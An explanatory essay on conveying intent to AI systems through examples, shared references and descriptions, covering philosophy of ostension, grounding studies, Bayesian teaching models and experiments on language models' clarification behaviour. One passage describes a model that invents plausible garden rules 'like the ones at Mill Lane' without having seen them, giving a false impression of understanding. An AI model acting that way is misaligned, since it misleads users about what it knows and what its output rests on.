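# Specifying intent to AI by examples and shared references rather than descriptions

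## What does it mean to specify intent by example?

Specifying intent by example means showing an AI system one or more cases of what one wants and letting it infer the rest. The usual alternative is to state the requirement in words. People instruct one another in both ways. A tailor, for example, can work from measurements or from an old jacket. The choice matters in computing because language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current AI agents, accept both words and examples in the same message, and because several other machine learning methods use only examples.

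Suppose someone who runs a community garden wants a language model to write rules for new volunteers. She can describe the result as a numbered list of commands, each a few words long, with a short reason and examples of the rule being broken and followed. She can instead paste in three rules she has already written, about watering, tools and the gate, and ask for ten more. Or she can write "do it like *The Elements of Style*", referring to Strunk and White's handbook of English usage, which is full of brief commands with right and wrong versions side by side. The last request is the shortest, but a reader who doesn't know the book would learn almost nothing from it.

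Her *intent* is what she wants the system to do, including in cases she has not mentioned, such as whether the rules should cover dogs. A *description* states in words the rule, goal or property she wants, and an instruction is a description phrased as a request to act. An *exemplar*, or example, is a particular case she offers to convey a more general intent. A *shared reference* is something both parties already know and can point to by name or gesture, such as the famous book in this case or an earlier draft in another. It relies on *common ground*, which is what both parties know and know that they both know. The terms overlap, since the handbook also works as an exemplar, but the text of a shared reference need not appear in the message.

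### The forms an example takes

The simplest place for an example is the prompt, the text that a model receives before it answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls including examples in a prompt few-shot or multishot prompting, and its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, lists clarity and examples as separate techniques. A prompt example often pairs an input with the desired response, such as a customer's complaint with a good reply. Such a pair is a *demonstration*, an example that consists of behaviour. A sequence of actions is also a demonstration, as when a person guides a robot's arm around a table. A user may also attach a reference file, such as last year's report or a program in a style she likes. Reference files tend to be long, and nothing in them marks which features she cares about. Finally, a developer may gather thousands of demonstrations and train a model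 on them.

A model can use examples in two different ways. One is *in-context learning*, which *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) defines as adapting to a task from a small set of input-output pairs in the prompt, with no update to the model's parameters. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Because the parameters don't change, the examples affect the model's output only while they are in the prompt.

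*Fine-tuning* changes the model's weights. The developer runs the model on an input, compares its output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired output more probable, and repeats this over the whole collection of examples. In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) trained a small version of Meta's Llama model on 20,000 samples of six-digit addition. Nobody had to write out a procedure for adding such numbers, and after training the model needs no samples in its prompt. However, a person can read a prompt and see everything the model received, but can't read weights that way. Anthropic makes this contrast in its documentation and adds that fine-tuning carries a risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses general knowledge.

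Besides words and examples, a third way to convey a goal is a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. Reinforcement learning trains a system, by trial and error, to collect as high a total as it can. Writing a good reward function is harder than it looks. If a designer gives a virtual dog one point for every step on the garden path and ten points for reaching the door, where the game ends, the dog scores highest by pacing the path and never reaching the door. This difficulty is one reason for *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers from demonstrations the reward function that the behaviour serves.

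### One example, many rules

Philosophers studied how examples can be misunderstood well before anyone could give examples to a machine. They usually discuss ostensive definition, which explains a word by pointing at something it applies to. In the *Blue Book*, notes he dictated to Cambridge students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein has someone point at a pencil and say "this is tove". The listener could take "tove" to mean pencil, round, wood, one, or hard, because the pencil is all of these things and the gesture is the same for each.

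In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines someone defining the number two by pointing at two nuts and saying, "This is called 'two'." He grants that the definition is perfectly exact, yet the listener may think "two" is the name of this particular group of nuts. The speaker could instead say, "This *number* is called 'two'," but that helps only a listener who knows what a number is, and the word "number" must itself be explained by more words or more pointing.

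Choosing a better sample does not solve the problem either. In a later passage of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein asks what shape a sample of the colour green should have. A rectangular one could be taken as a sample of green rectangles, and an irregular one as a sample of irregularity.

Wittgenstein thought pointing can teach a word when the listener already knows enough to interpret it. Someone who knows that a colour word is coming can learn "sepia" from a single patch. Someone who has played other board games can make use of "this is the king" because they already know what a piece in a game is. The same example can therefore convey more to one listener than to another.

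More examples can rule out some readings of a word but not others, as *Word and Object* (Quine, 1960) shows. A linguist is working, without an interpreter, on an unknown language. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a guess. The word might instead mean "white" or "animal", but the linguist can rule those out with a couple more tests, such as trying the word on a white thing that is not a rabbit. "Gavagai" might also apply to brief stages in a rabbit's life, or to a rabbit's attached parts. Wherever there is a rabbit to point at, there is also a stage of one and a part of one, so no amount of further pointing separates these readings. The linguist would have to ask whether this is the same gavagai as that one, which requires a command of the language that the linguist does not yet have.

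In practice, Quine says, the linguist settles on "rabbit" almost at once, because the linguist assumes that the speakers are enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for rabbit stages. Quine meant the case to support a much stronger thesis, that rival translations of a whole language can fit all the evidence equally well. A person making a request to an AI system does not need to settle that, but their examples can also be read in several ways. Another well-chosen example will rule out some readings, but the listener can rule out others only by assuming something about the person giving the examples.

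Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule, a problem called *underdetermination*. Let the examples be (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and let h be a *hypothesis*, a rule that a listener thinks the examples might stand for, with h(xᵢ) = yᵢ in every case. Take an input x* that is not among the examples, and define h′ to match h everywhere except at x*, where it gives a different output. Then h′ fits the examples exactly as well as h does. This argument requires only one unseen input and two possible outputs, so it applies to practically every task worth automating.

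Most rules built in this way are silly, and no sensible listener would entertain them. The damage comes from the rivals that a sensible listener does entertain. Tong and colleagues give a miniature of the situation in a prompt with two examples and a question:

Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?

One reading is "name the capital". Another is "name the largest city". The table sets out what each rule gives.

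| Country | "Capital" | "Largest city" |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| France | Paris | Paris |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul |
| USA | Washington DC | New York |

The examples Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris don't distinguish "capital" from "largest city", because both rules give the same answers. "Washington DC" and "New York" are therefore both faithful answers for the USA. If the examples are Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul instead, they rule out "capital", and the natural answer for the USA is New York.

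Even the pair Australia → Sydney and Turkey → Istanbul fits more than one rule. The rule could be "name the largest city" or "name the city that foreigners most often mistake for the capital". Both give New York for the USA, so the ambiguity does no harm there. It would matter for Japan, where the largest city is the capital. Adding Japan → Tokyo would rule out the second rule, even though that example can't distinguish "capital" from "largest city". How useful an example is depends on which rules the earlier examples have left possible.

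Ambiguous pairs like this are easy to find. The test sets in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) include "university: 大学", which is a correct translation into both Japanese and Chinese, while "onion: 玉ねぎ" is correct only in Japanese. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) uses "Hwasong-6: North Korea", which could match a missile with its producer or its country, whereas "Gmail: Google" can only match a product with its producer.

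### Descriptions have gaps too

The instruction "give the largest city" is clearer than the examples Tokyo and Paris, but the words "largest" and "city" still need interpreting, just as the examples did. The largest city in China is Chongqing by population inside the municipal boundary, and Shanghai by most counts of the built-up area. "Give the capital" is also ambiguous for South Africa, which has three capitals, and whoever wrote the instruction may never have thought about that case.

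Sometimes the two parties attach different meanings to the same word. Tong and colleagues mention a user of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply", to a model that has seen "revert" in computer code, where it mostly means "undo". Similarly, one user may use "bias" to mean a term in a regression equation, while another means unfairness. Mismatches can also occur across a whole set of instructions. *DAIL* (2025), a paper on agents that learn to follow commands, observes that people word similar tasks quite differently and use overlapping words for distinct tasks.

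More often, the description is correct but leaves something out. Fried, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatics in Language Grounding*, a survey of how context adds to literal meaning, note that speakers often only sketch what they mean and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. A cook who says "pass the knife" may want the bread knife, the butter knife or the steak knife, and the listener can usually tell which from the food on the counter. *Masked IRL* (2025) addresses the same problem in robotics. The command "stay away" does not specify what to avoid. If the person also demonstrates a path that bends away from the table, they probably mean the table. Without the command, the bend could have had some other purpose.

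*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) defines two useful terms for these differences. A description is *specific* to the degree that it leaves little uncertainty about the task, so a step-by-step workflow is more specific than "Write this report as an accountant." Its *reliability* is the probability that it is about the right task at all, since an instruction may be out of date or meant for another job. The paper defines these terms only for descriptions, but they also apply to examples. A reference file from two years ago can be very detailed and still be the wrong model to follow.

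Wittgenstein notes in *Philosophical Investigations* that a listener can misunderstand any general definition, just as they can misunderstand examples, so giving examples is not merely a substitute for a definition the speaker failed to find. He also describes an instruction that leaves something unsaid. Someone says, "Shew the children a game." The listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the first person protests that this was not the sort of game they meant. The protest is fair even if the speaker never thought of dice, let alone excluded them, when giving the order.

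That case raises a problem for the notion of intent, because if nobody had dice in mind, it is not obvious what the listener got wrong. Wittgenstein goes further and says that if someone else drew a sharp boundary around "game", he could not accept it as the one he had always wanted to draw, because he had not wanted to draw one. Likewise, a person who asks for ten garden rules may have no settled view about dogs until they see a rule about dogs. For practical purposes, we can call a reading wrong if it leads to a result that the person would reject on seeing it. By that test, gambling with dice is a wrong reading whatever the speaker was thinking, and a request is not at fault for leaving a question open if the person would accept either answer.

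Neither examples nor descriptions can fully specify an intent on their own, so it is more useful to compare how many wrong readings each leaves open for a given intent and listener, and how much effort each takes. The example Australia → Sydney does not rule out "capital city" for someone who does not know that the capital is Canberra, while "revert" is perfectly clear between two colleagues in Delhi. Descriptions take thought to write, and good examples take effort to find or make. Nguyen and colleagues point out that demonstrations take a lot of effort when the task is long, which is one reason today's prompts consist mostly of descriptions.

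## How do two parties come to share a reference?

Naming *The Elements of Style* saves words because both parties already know the book. Psychologists have studied how people develop shared references by giving them things to talk about that have no names. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students on opposite sides of a screen with identical sets of twelve cards. Each card showed a tangram, a black figure made from the seven pieces of a Chinese puzzle. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each of the eight pairs did this six times with the same figures, in a new order each time.

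The directors used an average of 41 words per figure on the first trial and 8 on the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from an average of 3.7 to about one. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front", had shortened this to "the person ice skating, with two arms" by the third trial, and ended with "the ice skater". The pairs made errors on only 2% of the figures, so the short descriptions were still clear enough.

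Some of the shortening happens because each card the matcher places leaves fewer to confuse with the next one, so less description is enough. On the first trial, the number of words fell by 4.6 with each position in the row. On the sixth it fell by only 0.4, although the cards were running out just as fast, so by then the phrases hardly depended on which other figures were left. Repetition alone doesn't explain the shortening either, because in older experiments of this kind by Krauss and Weinheimer, speakers shortened their phrases less when they were talking into a tape recorder.

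Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also ran a pilot with pictures of six common animals. Many directors just said "the zebra" or "the bear" the first time. So with the tangrams, the pairs probably used most of their early words to agree on how to see the figure.

The labels that survived were mostly shared references themselves, comparing a tangram to something outside the puzzle that both students already knew, such as a rabbit or an angel. Many directors started with a comparison and added geometry to be safe, but by the last trial 77% of the references used only a comparison. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs suggest that this is because recognizing the whole figure helps people find its parts. Someone who sees a skater can find the arms and the raised leg, but someone who has heard about a diamond and a column may still not see a candle.

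### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that in conversation, the speaker and listener establish a reference together. The speaker presents a phrase, and the listener accepts it, either by saying "okay" or by letting the conversation continue. If the listener doesn't accept it, one of them repairs, expands or replaces it, and the process repeats. In their experiment, a director described figures for a matcher to identify. When one director said "the rabbit", the matcher answered "Uh", and the director added that it was asleep with its ears pointing down. In another pair, the director described a figure as an upside-down hat, the matcher asked whether it was the guy pointing to the left, and the director used the matcher's phrase on the next trial. The share of figures settled with a single phrase and a single okay rose from 18% on the first trial to 84% on the sixth.

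Two parties come to share a reference through *grounding*, the process by which people establish that they have understood each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) apply this idea to everything people say. Grounding can stop once both parties believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", known as the grounding criterion. A guest who has to find your house needs a better grasp of the address than a stranger making small talk. Callers to British directory enquiries, who needed every digit, repeated the number back more than 70% of the time.

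Clark and Brennan think people look for positive signs that they've been understood and don't just wait for complaints. The sign can be an "uh huh", steady attention, or a reply that fits. A reply can also expose a misunderstanding. In a Marx Brothers routine they quote, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and his answer that he is very ticklish shows that he took "get hold of" literally.

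Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs propose that speakers and listeners minimise their combined work, from the first attempt at a reference to its acceptance. They call this the principle of *least collaborative effort*, in contrast to older theories, which held that speakers choose the shortest phrase that identifies the thing. The principle explains why speakers knowingly offer phrases that aren't good enough. They may be short of time, the full description may be too much to take in at once, or they may not know what the listener knows. In all these cases, it takes less work to try a phrase and let the listener object. On this view, a terse prompt to a language model is a sensible opening move, provided that the model does its share by asking about anything unclear.

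Once two people accept a reference, it joins their common ground and the next reference can build on it (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992). Brennan and Clark call the result a *conceptual pact*, a temporary agreement to see a thing in a certain way, which the two people mark by using the same words for it. In *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog*, Brennan (1996) notes that word choice varies a lot between conversations but little within one. For example, one tangram director saw a figure as an ice skater, while another saw it as a ballerina. Brennan and Clark held that a pact belongs to the partners who made it, though psychologists still disagree about how far that is true. People also adopt a computer system's terms, which Brennan considers similar in some ways to adopting another person's terms and different in others.

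### Knowing what the other knows

Two people can both know something without it being common ground. Clark and Marshall's *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* shows this with an example. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing at the Roxy cinema that night. Later Ann sees the late edition, which corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. If she then asks Bob whether he has seen the movie showing at the Roxy that night, he will think of the wrong film.

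Suppose instead that Bob has seen the correction too, and Ann knows it, but he doesn't know that she has seen it. Both now know which film is on, but Bob will still probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*, because he thinks she believes that film is on.

Clark and Marshall keep adding layers to the story, and every layer brings a new way to fail. Let p be the fact that the film is *Monkey Business*, and write K_A and K_B for "Ann knows that" and "Bob knows that". To be safe, Ann needs

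K_A p, K_A K_B p, K_A K_B K_A p, …

and so on without end. But people choose a phrase in a second or two, so they can't be checking an infinite list.

Clark and Marshall's solution, adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, is to look for one piece of evidence that supports the whole list. A state of affairs G is enough if both people have reason to believe G, G indicates to both that each of them has reason to believe it, and G indicates to both that p. Ann and Bob would have had such evidence if they had read the correction together, each in plain view of the other. The weaker the evidence, the more two people have to assume about each other. Clark and Marshall sort such evidence into four kinds, and the table adds, for each kind, a request to a language model that would rely on it.

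| Basis | What the speaker has to assume | A request that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Community membership | We both belong to a community where everyone knows this | "Do it like *The Elements of Style*" |
| Physical copresence | We are both attending to this now | "Match the chart in this screenshot" |
| Linguistic copresence | One of us mentioned this, and the other understood and can recall it | "Reword your second rule" |
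| Indirect copresence | This goes with something already present | "Keep the tone", after pasting in a letter |

Users can usually refer to famous works when prompting a model trained on a large part of the world's published text, but references that only one office or one family would recognize usually fail. "Like last time" also fails unless the prompt includes the text from last time.

A reference that only one party has can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose Ann asks Bob whether he has seen a film, and he wrongly thinks she means *A Day at the Races*. He might answer "Yes, twice". Because a fitting reply counts as evidence of understanding, they both carry on. If Ann had asked about the film where the brothers stow away on an ocean liner, Bob would have noticed that she meant a different one. A description gives the listener several details to check against each other, whereas a listener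 who attaches a name to the wrong thing has nothing to compare it with.

Listeners also have reasons to keep quiet when they do notice a problem. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a confidently spoken phrase pressures the listener to accept it. Objecting suggests that the speaker chose badly or that the listener is ignorant, and it takes an extra turn. So people sometimes pretend to understand and hope to work out the meaning later. A language model can give the same false impression of understanding without any such motive. If the woman with the community garden asks for rules "like the ones at Mill Lane", a model that has never seen those rules can still write ten plausible ones, and she may not find out that they were invented until she compares them with the originals.

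### What the medium costs

How people come to share a reference depends on what the medium lets them do easily. Clark and Brennan list eight features a medium can have. In face-to-face talk, people share their surroundings, see and hear each other, receive words as the other produces them, can both send signals at once, and take turns in order. Email has only the other two features, which let the reader review a message later and the writer revise it before sending.

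They then list eleven costs that change with these features. A pause to compose a sentence is awkward in person but goes unnoticed by letter. Changing speakers takes almost no effort in person but is slow by letter, so letter writers try to do more in each turn. Misunderstandings are also harder to correct when the other person can't interrupt, and they tend to grow. In a study by Cohen, people explained how to assemble a water pump either by telephone or by keyboard. Those on the telephone were more likely to ask their partner to identify a part before going on.

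A typed request to a language model is more like email than conversation. The person can revise it before sending, but the model receives nothing until then, so it can't signal confusion while the person is writing. If the model then works alone for an hour, a wrong guess in the first minute can spoil the rest. Clark and Brennan say that pointing and displaying take a lot of effort where people don't share surroundings, but attaching a file to a prompt takes a few seconds. Typing a careful description takes much longer, so typed prompts favour examples.

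### Do language models check that they have understood?

In 2024 Omar Shaikh and colleagues found that language models produce far fewer grounding acts than people do and tend to write as if common ground already existed. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues examined logs of real conversations from three datasets. WildChat and Bing Chat record people talking to OpenAI's models, while in MultiWOZ a person plays the assistant. After checking a language model's labels against their own on a sample, they used the model to label the function of each turn.

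Shaikh and colleagues found that the models asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while their users did so in 6%. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models.

The clarification figure needs care because it compares assistants with users, who have a different job. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of their turns. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with the models and in 3% with human assistants. So the models asked about as often as human assistants did, though clarification seems to have been needed much more in the models' conversations. Some of the gap in corrections may come from the requests, since the datasets cover different tasks, and Shaikh and colleagues warn that direct comparison is difficult.

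The assistants differed more clearly in what they did instead of asking. The models gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. This is one way of dealing with uncertainty, but it leaves the user to find the right part. The models also produced too many acknowledgements, which are supposed to be evidence of understanding. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message dealt with a misunderstanding rose from 12% at the start to 30% after a message that had already done so.

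People often don't ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people in a building task mostly acted on an ambiguous phrase straight away, even though they might have to ask about it later, while language models sometimes asked at once. Guessing is reasonable when the partner will see the mistake and can easily correct it, as the principle of least collaborative effort would predict. Asking may also have a drawback, as *Is That Clear?* (2026) hypothesizes that users who have answered a model's questions may feel understood and then check its answer less carefully.

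### Do they adapt to a particular speaker?

The closest equivalent of the tangram experiment for language models is a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi, in which models that accept images played repeated reference games. Some models could follow a partner whose labels got shorter, but they did not shorten their own without heavy prompting. Later work has tested the related skill of learning how far to trust a particular speaker to leave things out.

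Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested three models from 2025 on instructions for building with coloured blocks, given by two invented speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out the colour or the number of blocks. The natural guess is that the new structure matches the last one. That guess was always right with Pia, but wrong 8 times out of 12 with Lisa. After every attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted, so it could learn how the speakers differed.

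In the first experiment, the models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. When instructions were incomplete, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia. The gap was 0.28 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. The speaker made no difference when instructions were complete. So at least two of the models treated Lisa's omissions as unsafe but her actual words as reliable.

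In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking a question. Suppose a model thinks its guess is right with probability p, and that an answer would tell it the correct structure. Its expected score is 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points if it guesses and 10 − 5 = 5 if it asks, so it should ask whenever p is below 0.75. Since p is 1 for Pia and one third for Lisa, a model that knew both speakers would never question Pia and would question Lisa all 12 times.

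| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

None of the models came close to that pattern. GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest drop in confidence with Lisa, yet it never asked her anything. Gemini asked at almost every opportunity, which was right for Lisa but wasted nearly 60 points on Pia. Both speakers left out the same amount of information, but Lisa's omissions were harder to fill. When asked afterwards to compare the two, the models said that Lisa left out more.

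The human comparison is weak evidence for the opposite. Only half of the participants typed any questions, and they did so on 37% of trials with Lisa and 28% with Pia, even though nobody answered them.

*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) finds a similar gap between what a model represents and what it does, this time by examining the model's internal activations. In each test message, someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. Half the messages seek admiration and half seek criticism. The final words are identical, and only an earlier clause reveals the intent. Kwon trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations, and tested it on phrasings it had not seen. The probe identified the intent perfectly in six open models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. A classifier given only the words did no better than chance.

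The models' replies were less reliable. When the person wanted admiration, three of the six models withheld feedback only 57% to 65% of the time, while the other three did so 82% to 93% of the time. The probe could also identify the intent when the person never stated it, for example when the object was a birthday present for their mother or was going into a portfolio. It was right 87% to 95% of the time in these cases, though the words alone revealed more of the intent.

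A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so Kwon also changed the activations directly. In one small model, Qwen-3B, adding a direction related to the intent raised the rate of suitable replies from 65% to 98%. Kwon had to search for the direction that worked, and it came from a later layer than the one where the probe first peaked, so the link between the probe and the intervention is close but not exact. The failure may be specific to small models, since all three that showed it had 8 billion parameters or fewer. An explicit instruction worked as well as the intervention, so a user who wants admiration for a birdhouse can ask for it.

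## How can a listener infer the rule behind an example?

The tangram players could talk until they agreed, but a listener often has to act on one example, as a language model does when someone pastes in a letter and asks for more like it. Many rules fit the letter, but the person's choice of this letter over others they could have sent is further evidence of which rule they meant.

### What the speaker could have said instead

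Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned this kind of reasoning into equations. In their game, a speaker uses a single word to pick out one of three objects. Suppose the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker says "blue". The word fits two objects, but a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one. So the speaker probably means the blue square.

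The *rational speech act (RSA) model* reaches this conclusion in three steps. It starts with a literal listener, L₀, who considers only whether the word is true. Let r be an object, w a word, and |w| the number of objects present that w is true of. Then

L₀(r | w) = 1/|w| if w is true of r, and 0 otherwise.

The speaker, S₁, wants this listener to pick the right object, and chooses a word with probability

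S₁(w | r) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(r | w) − D(w)]).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the values for all the words still need scaling to add up to one. D(w) is a penalty for saying w, which might depend on its length. The number α measures how reliably the speaker picks the best word. At α = 0 the speaker is equally likely to use any true word, and when α is large the speaker almost always uses the best one. Frank and Goodman gave every word the same penalty and set α to 1, which reduces the formula to S₁(w | r) ∝ 1/|w|.

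Finally, the pragmatic listener, L₁, applies Bayes' rule to that speaker:

L₁(r | w) ∝ S₁(w | r) P(r).

P(r) is the prior probability that the speaker would talk about r. In the example, a speaker who means the blue square can say "blue" or "square". Each word is true of two objects, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1, so the speaker says "blue" with probability (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. With equal priors, the pragmatic listener who hears "blue" assigns the blue square a probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/3) = 3/5.

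Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. One group bet on which word a speaker would use, and a second heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. A third group was told that the speaker had used a word the group didn't know, and its bets supplied the prior. The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' at 0.99. The listeners' figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because it includes easy predictions, such as that anyone who hears "blue" will bet nothing on a green object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation is still high, at 0.87.

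### From words to examples

The same reasoning works for examples if an example d takes the place of the word and a rule h takes the place of the object. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a learner and a teacher with two equations:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

P(h) is the learner's prior belief in rule h, P_teacher(d | h) is the probability that a teacher with h in mind shows d, and P_learner(h | d) is the learner's belief in h after seeing d. As before, α measures how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. Choosing examples by the second equation is called *pedagogical sampling*.

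Each equation depends on the solution to the other, so Shafto and colleagues solve them by repeated calculation. They start with a teacher who picks examples at random, work out what a learner would conclude, let the teacher choose with that learner in mind, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The starting point matters because the equations generally have more than one solution. The model describes where good reasoning would end up and doesn't assume that people run this loop in their heads, since they may get there by some shortcut.

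### One thank-you note

Suppose the woman with the community garden pastes in a thank-you note from her files and asks a language model to find the others like it. A quarter of the letters on file are thank-you notes, a quarter are invitations, and the rest are long letters to the council. The model considers two rules. Under the narrow rule, N, she wants only thank-you notes. Under the broad rule, B, she wants short notes, which means thank-you notes and invitations in equal numbers. Each rule has a prior of 1/2. Write t for "the example is a thank-you note". Because the priors are equal, they cancel, and Bayes' rule becomes

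P(N | t) = P(t | N) / [P(t | N) + P(t | B)].

So the answer depends on how likely a thank-you note was under each rule, and that depends on how she picked it.

She may have picked the example without regard to the rule. Say she pulled a letter from the files at random, looked at it, and said it was the sort of thing she wanted. She had a 1/4 chance of pulling out a thank-you note whichever rule she had in mind, so the listener's belief in N stays at 1/2. Shafto and colleagues call this weak sampling.

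In strong sampling, she picks at random from the letters she wants. Then P(t | N) = 1 and P(t | B) = 1/2, so belief in N is 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The broad rule becomes less likely because, under it, she could just as easily have picked an invitation.

Now suppose she chose the note to help the model, with α = 1, and start from the learner who expects strong sampling. On seeing a thank-you note, that learner gives N a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3. On seeing an invitation, it is certain of B, because N doesn't allow invitations. A teacher with B in mind therefore shows a thank-you note with probability

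P_teacher(t | B) = (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4,

and an invitation the rest of the time. A teacher with N in mind can only show a thank-you note. A learner who knows all this believes in N with probability 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5.

The next round starts from that learner, who gives B only 1/5. A teacher with B in mind shows a thank-you note with probability (1/5)/(1/5 + 1) = 1/6, so belief in N rises to 6/7, and it approaches 1 with further rounds. In the limit, a teacher who wanted both kinds would always show an invitation, so a thank-you note proves the narrow rule.

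| How she picked the note | P(t \| N) | P(t \| B) | Belief in N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without regard to the rule | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| At random from what she wants | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| To help, one round | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| To help, two rounds | 1 | 1/6 | 6/7 |
| To help, three rounds | 1 | 1/8 | 8/9 |

An RSA listener would get 3/4 after one round, not 4/5, because its literal listener starts by splitting belief equally between the two rules. With more rounds, this value also tends to 1.

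Enough random examples can also narrow down the rule. If a rule allows |h| equally likely items, n independent random picks have probability 1/|h|ⁿ, so each new example favours the smaller rule by the same factor. Psychologists call this the size principle. Two random thank-you notes have a probability of 1/4 under the broad rule, the same as one helpful note gives after one round, so in this case one chosen example is as informative as two random ones.

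People follow the size principle in many tasks, but language models may not do so by default. Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, used a game in which a program prints numbers up to 100, such as 2, 16 and 4, and the player says whether it would also print some other number. If the program were printing even numbers, it would be a strange coincidence that all three are powers of two. By their count there are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two, so one number favours "powers of two" by about 7 to 1, and three numbers favour it by (50/7)³, or about 364 to 1.

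Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o, and found no strong sign that they preferred the smallest rule when the prompt gave only the numbers. When the prompt also listed each number's properties, such as being even or a power of two, the preference began to appear, and GPT-4o's answers came close to people's. Gaps in the models' knowledge of the numbers didn't explain the difference. They seem to have known the properties but not treated them as rival rules until the prompt listed them. These are old models, and newer ones may consider such rules without the list.

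### How people choose and read examples

Shafto and colleagues tested their equations with a rectangle on a computer screen. Eighteen students saw the rectangle and clicked on two points to help someone else guess where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points inside were in the corners, whereas random clicks would have been spread evenly. Of the points outside, 97% were in the band nearest the edge, where they rule out the most rectangles larger than the real one.

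Learners interpret the points the same way. When people believed a teacher had chosen two points inside the rectangle, they drew the rectangle with those points near opposite corners, but people who had picked the two points themselves did not. A learner needs six points to be certain of a rectangle (two inside and four just outside), but two well-chosen points are enough for a good guess if the learner knows that somebody chose them.

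The model's fit was not perfect. With one point inside and one outside, the model predicts that the inside point will be in a corner, but only the students who had already played the teacher drew it that way. The others did the opposite. Teaching first also helped in a later experiment on cause and effect. Perhaps people find it easier to remember their own choices as a teacher than to imagine someone else's.

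Which examples help also depends on what the learner can perceive. In an older experiment by Avrahami and colleagues, people taught a category of semicircles that differed in size and in the angle of a line. Neighbouring cases were hard to tell apart, and the teachers avoided examples near the category boundary. A borderline example helps only if the learner can tell which side of the boundary it is on. When Shafto and colleagues added perceptual noise to their model, it predicted the same choices.

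### When nobody chose the example

A learner who expects helpful examples will draw the wrong conclusion from random ones. Shafto and colleagues showed this with cards that each had a line between 8 and 22 mm long, with most lines close to the average of 14.5 mm. Twenty-eight people each chose three cards to teach someone else which lengths were typical, and nearly half chose a short line, a medium one and a long one. Three cards drawn at random tend to be closer together in length.

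Another 84 people then saw three cards and judged whether lines of other lengths belonged to the same category. Some saw cards chosen by a teacher and others saw random cards. Within each group, some were told that a teacher had chosen the cards and others that the cards were random. People who saw random cards but believed a teacher had chosen them accepted the narrowest range of lengths, because they took the shortest and longest lines as deliberate signs of where the category ended. People who saw a teacher's cards but believed they were random accepted the widest range. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) notes that people who made the same mistake in the rectangle game, thinking helpful examples were random, did worse.

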